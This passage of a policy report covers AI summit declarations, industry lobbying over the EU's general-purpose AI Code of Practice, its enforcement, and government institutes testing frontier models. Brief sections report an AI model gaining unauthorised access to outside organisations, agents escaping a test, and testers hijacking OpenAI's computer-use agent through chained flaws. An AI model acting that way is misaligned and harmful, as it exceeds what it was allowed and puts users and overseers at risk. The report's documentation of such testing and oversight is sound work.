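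The exclusion may have been a result of security measures. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reports that the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty. Security is less likely to explain other choices. Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, pointed out that the summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Her own panel, the only all-women panel, took place in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

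Supporters of the larger format answer that fewer than thirty countries attended Bletchley. Carnegie counts over a hundred by 2025, and the Press Information Bureau (2026) reports a similar number in New Delhi's working groups. Many of the added countries are poor, and questions such as whether AI works in their languages or whether they can afford the computing power had hardly come up at the first summit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the attention to human welfare and told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used New Delhi's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

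This defence of the summit is fair but applies mainly to governments. Officials from poorer countries joined the working groups that prepared the outcomes, while campaigners and researchers from those countries were mostly limited to panels.

### Four declarations compared

The declarations show how much the summits' subject changed. The table shows how often seven terms appear in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the leaders' text in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), the Paris statement, and the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of countries. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

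| Term | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Safety language did decline, but the Seoul column makes the early part of the decline look larger than it was. The Seoul leaders' text is the shortest of the four, and ministers adopted a much more detailed statement the next day. That statement, included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024), covers models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The Paris column slightly overstates the attention to safety, because two of the four uses of "safety" in that text refer to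 the earlier summits.

The count for "innovation" barely changed, so the counts do not show talk of innovation replacing talk of safety. The emphasis on voluntary measures did grow. In New Delhi, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed a text that labels nearly every initiative voluntary. The topic of the working group on "safe and trusted AI" appears in the text as "Secure and Trusted AI". In that passage, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, but they name no particular danger.

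Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and Brookings describes panels there on how to test models that already score near the top of existing benchmarks. Little of this safety discussion appears in the document that governments endorsed.

### What could explain the change

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute blames the companies. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), she argues that the United States' endorsement, after it refused to sign in Paris, shows that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The wording does suit companies that prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules.

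The dates suggest that companies did not shape the New Delhi text at the summit itself. Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. It already contained the phrase about industry-led measures and did not mention safety. The expo opened six days later, so neither the keynotes nor Modi's roundtable could have removed safety from the text. Companies may have lobbied Indian officials before 10 February, but no earlier draft is public. Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments also had the Paris text early, three days before the summit opened and four days before Vance spoke.

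Not all the developers wanted less talk of danger. After Paris, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to security risks. In New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime. These statements committed the companies to little, because they didn't call for any rules, but they would be odd coming from an industry that was trying to keep the subject off the programme.

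The host governments' industrial aims explain the new subjects better. France wanted investment and a market for its own developer, Mistral. India wanted data centres, chips and customers for its technology firms. On the sidelines of its summit, it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains. Both governments would have had reason to hold a trade fair without any request from American developers.

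Other governments' preferences probably mattered too. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If officials at the New Delhi summit had the same priorities, then including sixty more countries would by itself have moved the agenda away from frontier risk.

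The shift began before the change of US administration. Leaders in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusion beside safety in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The new administration is a much more plausible cause of the later changes in wording. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The Paris statement, which the US refused to sign, commits to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel and mentions human rights three times. The New Delhi text does neither, and uses "voluntary" ten times. The US objection to international authority would have required these edits whether or not any company wanted them. The signatories of the New Delhi text also include Russia, Iran and Myanmar, which may have made human rights harder to mention, although China had accepted the term in Paris.

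The evidence suggests that host governments changed the summits' focus and that US policy influenced the terms on which countries could agree. Companies may also have influenced the declarations, but this is undocumented. Their influence on the invitations, speaking slots and deals is much easier to see. These explanations overlap because governments often form their industrial aims in conversation with the companies that would benefit. Cédric O, for example, was France's digital minister before he became a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

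### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure industry influence around these events more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, private meetings, disregard of existing laws and the sponsorship of research. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles about AI regulation.

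The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around four events: the Bletchley summit, the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the Seoul summit and the Paris summit. To choose these, the team narrowed 24,629 Google News results to Reuters articles with relevant words in the title, then to 181 judged relevant, and sampled 75 spread over the periods. The New Delhi summit took place too late to be included.

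Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. The low initial agreement suggests that applying the categories takes considerable judgement, so another team might have reached a rather different total.

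The study also recorded arguments used to justify such conduct, counting them separately from the 249 instances. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape at 15%. The largest groups of mechanisms were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and evasion or disputed interpretations of existing law, such as copyright and privacy rules.

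The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues had collected the forum's articles because they dealt with capture, so a high figure is expected there. The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two around the earlier summits to about three around Paris, which may reflect more industry pressure or more reporting on it. The rise also coincided with a new US president who had several technology billionaires among his supporters.

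The counts do not show an effect on policy. A story about an executive complaining about regulation is counted even if officials ignore the complaint, while successful but unreported lobbying is not. By the definitions of Wei and colleagues or Carpenter and Moss, most of the 249 instances are possible means of capture, not cases of it. Birhane's team describe the study as primarily descriptive and decline to estimate how much capture occurs. The study is useful for showing how often officials repeat industry's arguments. Articles in which governments adopted an industry framing most often also contained an appeal to competitiveness, the argument both France and India made for their summits.

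### The leaders' meetings of 2026

Since New Delhi, company heads have gained closer access to government leaders. At the G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with heads of government. Tanner's team call the invitation unprecedented. The lunch covered regulation, networks and infrastructure.

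Only some of the results favoured the companies. The leaders called for AI products safe for children by design and for joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards a common framework, which companies selling in many countries would welcome. The leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's system for companies to report how they manage risks, although ministers had updated it in May. Nothing published about the lunch shows whether the executives influenced that omission.

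The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Its four themes included "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and human oversight. Members also heard the first report of a 40-person scientific panel led by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities, but it made no policy recommendations because its chairs feared they would politicise the evidence. A diplomat-led UN forum with very broad membership therefore gave safety more space than the New Delhi summit had. That weakens the argument that wider membership alone displaced safety in New Delhi, though the Geneva meeting ended with less for governments to sign.

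Companies have a larger formal role in the AI for Good Global Commission, which started the same week. Its roughly 44 members include the presidents or prime ministers of several countries, heads of UN agencies and executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, launched it with Rwanda's president and the head of the UN's telecoms agency. Its stated priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That goal is hard to oppose, and it would also bring the commission's corporate members new customers.

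Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates says it will co-host that meeting and hold the one in 2028, which Hickok and colleagues described in April as unconfirmed. The series has no secretariat and nobody to check whether companies and governments keep their promises, so each host can start again with a new theme.

Britain wants to return to the question of control through the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Seoul commitments left the most to companies on disclosure and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should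 come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

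## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models but gives little detail on how to carry them out. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way.

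While the experts were writing the code, companies held none of the six roles that define a co-convened forum. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, hosted the meetings and chose the participants and the chairs, who wrote the text. But the developers had their own meetings with the chairs and could threaten not to sign the code.

### What the Code adds to the law

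Under the Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, inform the firms that build products on it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The Act treats the most powerful models as a source of "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

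The Act does not specify which tests to run or what result would be too dangerous. EU product laws usually leave such questions to technical standards, which committees drawn largely from industry take several years to write. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late and chose a code because standards could not be ready in time. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) likewise describes the Code as help for companies while other bodies develop the standards.

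The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer that signs, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models are classed as having systemic risk.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied, and divided the work among four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on companies' internal governance. Bengio was also leading the International AI Safety Report at the time. Some people worried about catastrophic risk were now writing the text, whereas in the EU's earlier expert group they had to persuade sceptical colleagues.

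In each round, the chairs published a draft and the working groups met online to discuss it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an official account from March 2025, participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also met separately with model developers before writing the next draft.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites applications and opens a public consultation, which draws more than 430 responses |
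| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model developers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce them |

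### Who had the chairs' ear

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German organisation, published the main investigation of the drafting, *Coded for Privileged Access*, in April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Their report relies on interviews, several of them anonymous, and confidential lobby papers. It covers the process only up to the third draft.

The two groups found that developers had far more access than anyone else. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, but about 350 of them had no access to the developers' workshops. In the large online meetings, most participants submitted questions beforehand through an app called Slido and voted for other people's. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants had no chat and could not unmute themselves, but they could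 react to a speaker with emojis.

Industry also complained about access. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, a US firm with many technology clients, estimated in an article for IAPP that developers made up about 4% of the participants. They argued that developers should have a more prominent role because the Code was addressed to them and they understood the technology best.

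The two sides' figures are compatible. The campaign groups counted fifteen US companies on the list for the developers' workshops, "nearly half" of the total, so the list had just over thirty names. That is about 8% of the approved organisations, and a smaller share of the individual participants. Developers were a small minority in the large meetings, where few people could speak, but they also had small meetings alone with the chairs.

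The Commission rejected the criticism. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the drafting, which describes dedicated workshops for developers in addition to the general meetings, including a fourth round in March 2025. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told campaigners that only minor changes were still possible.

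The Act gave the Commission a better defence. It lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission included civil society groups without having to. Separate meetings with developers are also a sensible way to learn whether a proposed test is feasible.

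The campaign groups' description of the large meetings is probably a little too bleak. They mention that participants could apply for speaking slots, though the deadline sometimes fell before the document under discussion had arrived. The European Writers' Council, one of the participants they interviewed, repeated the complaint under its own name in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), calling the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

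Much less is known about what the developers told the chairs. The Commission promised transparency about the workshops, but sources told the campaign groups that other participants did not receive the minutes. In December 2025, five months after the Code came out, a researcher was still requesting the minutes from the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents rules. Outsiders can compare the drafts with the lobby papers, but without the minutes they cannot tell which argument persuaded the chairs.

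In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text during the last weeks of drafting. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and names no source for the claim. Gardhouse and Kolt's paper cites the article, but Amin Oueslati co-wrote both, so the paper does not independently confirm the claim.

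### The consultants

The AI Office also paid the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 for helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

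How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the campaign groups that the consultants organised meetings and handled communications, which gives little control over a text, but also that they reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. A summary can leave out an argument before any chair reads it. Padova and Thess, writing from industry's side, had also warned against letting consultants screen comments and draw conclusions from them. Wavestone would not say which tasks it performed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties are legal and are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

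In May 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman had warned about a similar contract in 2020. It does not appear to have published an inquiry or a decision on the new complaint, but it did open an inquiry into another complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, about who writes the Act's technical standards. In its letter to the Commission, included in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked for the names and employers of the standards committee's members and the number who come from industry.

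### Four provisions from draft to final text

The final Code settles some of the questions that the campaign groups raised but could not answer in April. The table tracks the three provisions that companies contested most openly and one that safety researchers particularly wanted.

| Provision | First drafts, late 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not on the required list, but developers must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |
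| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No specific measure |
| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Independent experts assess models where appropriate | Required before release unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required before release, with two exceptions |
| Loss of control | On the required list | On the required list | On the required list |

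Google and Microsoft sent EU governments lobby papers that asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made this change. A developer would have to examine the risk only if it could reasonably foresee it and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

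The matching words show that the two companies coordinated, or that both copied from a common source such as a trade association. They don't show that the papers changed the chairs' minds, because the companies also had a respectable legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination arguably falls outside that definition. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so impartial drafters could have settled the question either way.

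Supporters of the change can also point out that another part of the Act deals with discrimination by specific products, such as hiring software. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed those rules, which cover high-risk systems, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a model's developer has no firm duty to check for discrimination, and the high-risk rules impose none on a firm that builds a hiring tool with the model.

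The final text requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks in broader categories, including fundamental rights. This is somewhat stricter than the March draft, but developers still decide whether they have found such a risk, so Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had asked for.

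**Copyright.** A business lobby paper called copyright the "make or break" chapter, and a non-profit representative told the campaign groups that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was far weaker than its resistance on copyright. The early drafts called for developers to check datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft replied that such measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The March draft called only for reasonable efforts to get information, and the July text omitted the measure. Developers that obtain books from third parties are still subject to copyright law, but the Code does not specifically require them to check where the books came from.

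This is the clearest gain for industry in the Code, and it went further than the campaign groups had reported. It mattered to writers because they rarely know which of their works a company has used. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without a list of titles, writers could not file complaints or check whether companies respected an author's refusal.

The rule on model output, by contrast, became stricter after the third draft, published in March. According to the campaign groups, that draft had replaced the second draft's prohibition on infringing uses with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final text asks developers to use technical safeguards to prevent a model from unlawfully reproducing its training material, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

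**Outside evaluation.** The Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but does not require outsiders to do it. Padova and Thess listed third-party audits among the subjects they considered beyond the Code's proper scope. The chairs kept the audits, and the requirement became firmer after the first draft. Independent evaluators must test a systemic-risk model before release unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked early and found no qualified evaluator.

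Under the Code, a company that has had outsiders test a large model can release a smaller version without a second outside test if the smaller one does worse on every dangerous task. If the company's next model is much better at finding security flaws, this exception no longer applies and the company has to look for an outside evaluator. In Seoul, companies had promised only to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". The weakness of the new rule is that the company chooses the evaluator and decides whether the candidates are qualified, which resembles the way drug companies ran the checks on the short cancer test.

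**Loss of control.** All four versions include the risk that people can no longer direct, change or shut down a model, though the second draft called it a loss of human oversight. The Code now makes developers assess this risk, as safety researchers had wanted. The researchers also wanted the use of models to automate AI research listed as a separate systemic risk, as it was in the first draft, but the final list omits it.

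Bengio and the other chairs probably deserve some of the credit for keeping loss of control on the required list. But the campaign groups quote no lobby paper that asked for its removal, and the leading developers already tracked similar dangers in the frameworks they had published around the Seoul summit, so keeping it placed little extra burden on them. Harmful manipulation is better evidence of the chairs' independence, because it stayed on the list even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025.

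Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code says little about how to keep control of AI models. It lists a model's ability to evade oversight as a source of risk, but discusses neither emergency stops nor oversight procedures for AI agents. Experts put this danger on a mandatory list, but left most of the remedy to developers, who choose the measures they consider appropriate and justify the choice to the AI Office.

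Carpenter's suggestion of using a statute's intent to represent the public interest works better here than in the earlier AI cases, because the Act existed before the drafting began. Dropping the dataset checks does not obviously depart from that intent, since the Act asks only for a policy to comply with copyright law. A lesser-known clause on energy records may be a clearer departure. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires developers to keep information on the energy used to develop a model, while the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only judge the Code as a whole. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Nobody has shown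 that a company requested the exemption.

### The leverage of not signing

A voluntary code that no major developer signs would embarrass the officials who commissioned it. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that such a code would be "a joke", and expected the drafters to give companies just enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some in the EU had made signatures the measure of success, which let companies threaten not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. The same month, after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

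The threat to refuse to sign had limits, because a company that refuses must still satisfy the Act by showing that its own methods work as well as the Code's. That takes effort and leaves the company less certain of the result. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects to need 10 units of effort to prove compliance its own way and 7 to follow the Code, so it signs. If the Code adds outside evaluation, following it takes 9 units, and the developer still signs. If the Code also adds copyright checks on every dataset, following it takes 12, and the developer refuses.

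The drafters could therefore make the Code stricter only until signing became more burdensome than not signing. The Commission could influence how the two options compared. It told developers that it would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code, which it said would bring more predictability and less paperwork. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Companies in the American facial recognition talks could refuse everything and face no rule, but developers that refused to sign the Code had the same legal duties as signatories and a harder way of meeting them. Most of the large developers decided that refusing was not worth it.

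Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more power than it used. The Act allowed it to give a successful Code general validity across the EU, or to write common rules itself if the Code failed. Even a strict Code that no company had signed might therefore have become the official benchmark. But that would have taken time, and a small office would have had to defend each requirement against companies that had never accepted it.

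Besides the companies' threats, other pressures favored a weaker Code. The US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code, and Vice President Vance had attacked EU rules at the Paris summit. The Commission had also made "competitiveness" a priority and abandoned a proposed law on liability for AI, so it might have softened the text without hearing from Google. The change on discrimination is the best evidence that lobbying had a direct effect, because the request was so specific. The general shift from obligations to "reasonable efforts" could have come from lobbying or from these other pressures.

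A day after publication, the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, still called the Code's burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Companies have reason to complain about any rule, so the criticism is little evidence of how strict the Code is, but they had evidently not obtained everything they wanted.

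Civil society groups could also refuse to take part, though their refusal had less force. Reporters Without Borders left the talks. Others stayed because they feared that the minimum requirements would fall even further without them. One of them told the campaign groups, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it". The privacy groups that left the American talks in 2015 could at least prevent a consensus there. The EU's Code needed approval from the Commission and the member states and signatures from developers, but it did not need any rights group to sign.

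### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Between those two counts, one company joined and eight names disappeared. All eight belonged to small organisations, some of which may never have developed general-purpose models.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
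|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| On the list for the developers' workshops, but not a signatory | Apple and Hugging Face, among others |

The September list comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and left out the one on copyright, which fits the pattern of the lobbying, but it also left out the one on transparency. It has to prove by other means that it meets its copyright and transparency duties. Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

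The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the Code consistently. It is closer to a jointly run forum than the drafting process was, because the companies help run the body that discusses how to interpret their own obligations. Rights groups cannot join as signatories. If the taskforce settles what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard or a "qualified" evaluator, it will influence the Code's effect more than many of the comments on the drafts did.

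### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not penalise anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to check the work of companies that employ thousands, so they will depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators tell them.

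The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The new requests assume that companies have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way, so the Code also serves as a checklist for companies that refused to sign. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients.

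The first public test came in October and concerned two signatories. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, says that the AI Office questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". After the same break-in, Britain's committee chair had to ask a minister whether voluntary promises were enough, whereas the EU could demand answers from OpenAI.

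It is uncertain whether the AI Office can do more. Lawyers dispute that the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This is probably partly because the Act mainly governs models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The Code covers risk management throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is only a way to show compliance with the Act and cannot extend the Act's reach. By early December 2026 the AI Office had announced no fine under these rules, and its public enforcement had gone no further than the requests for information.

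## Government AI safety institutes and the companies they test

Britain and the United States were testing AI models by agreement with developers before the EU could demand access to them. Both countries set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and neither institute can force a developer to hand anything over. Government funds the institutes, employs the testers and decides what to publish. The developer negotiates the terms and chooses which models to share, so it has some control over what the institute can examine. This relationship is the strongest evidence that cooperation lets safety experts influence what companies do, because government testers have found serious flaws and companies have fixed them.

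### What each side provides

The US institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart.

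Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the institute in May 2026. By then it had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it partly measures the refusals. Testing a version with fewer safeguards helps show what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its filters.

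British testers have had similar access. OpenAI gave the UK institute materials for testing its safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also built special versions for the testers, and its staff met them about once a week.

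| | Examples |
|---|---|
| Developers provide | Early models, versions without safeguards, internal policies, engineers' time |
| Institutes provide | Reports of flaws, methods of attack, expertise in biology, cybersecurity and intelligence |
| The public rarely sees | Results for unreleased models, details of attacks, designs of safeguards |

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a full account of a successful attack would help other attackers. But the secrecy also means outsiders learn about most tests only if the company or the institute chooses to describe them.

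The agreements can also cover matters unrelated to testing. In December 2025 Britain signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the UK institute closer cooperation and offers British scientists priority access to the company's AI tools for research. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, describes the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding (DSIT 2025). If the department wants these tools, it has another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

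### Flaws that companies fixed

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws. They at first thought OpenAI's other protections would keep an attacker from using the flaws, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

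The British institute tested OpenAI's defenses against biological misuse in rounds from May to August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement of the rules and the training of some filters. By the end, defeating the whole system took sophisticated methods, and developing such an attack set off many warnings.

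Anthropic reported a similar partnership the same day. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. Anthropic changed its defences partly because of what they found, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

These accounts come mainly from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed both posts when they appeared, and two weeks later NIST (2025) cited them as evidence of CAISI's results. Both sides benefit when their cooperation is seen as successful, and outsiders can't check the accounts against the test records. Still, the details are specific, and a company has little reason to invent a flaw that would have let strangers take over its customers' sessions.

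The testers influenced how well a safeguard worked, but OpenAI decided what the safeguard should prevent and when to launch. The British team tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", and OpenAI's account does not mention any finding that delayed or stopped a release.

### The consortium and the Homeland Security board

In February 2024, the US Commerce Department also launched a larger and looser arrangement, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Its more than 200 members included the main developers, chipmakers, banks, universities, a few state agencies and non-profits such as METR and the Center for Democracy & Technology. NIST ran it, and each member signed a research agreement. Five working groups dealt with risk management for generative AI, AI-generated content, tests of what models can do, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), and safety and security.

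Access was therefore much wider than at the Senate's closed forums, but the consortium's effect is hard to trace. NIST published guidance on several of the same subjects in 2024 and early 2025, including a draft on preventing misuse of powerful models. It issued the guidance under its own name, and the texts do not show which member proposed what. Because the consortium had so many members, joining it probably mattered less than having a direct agreement to test a model.

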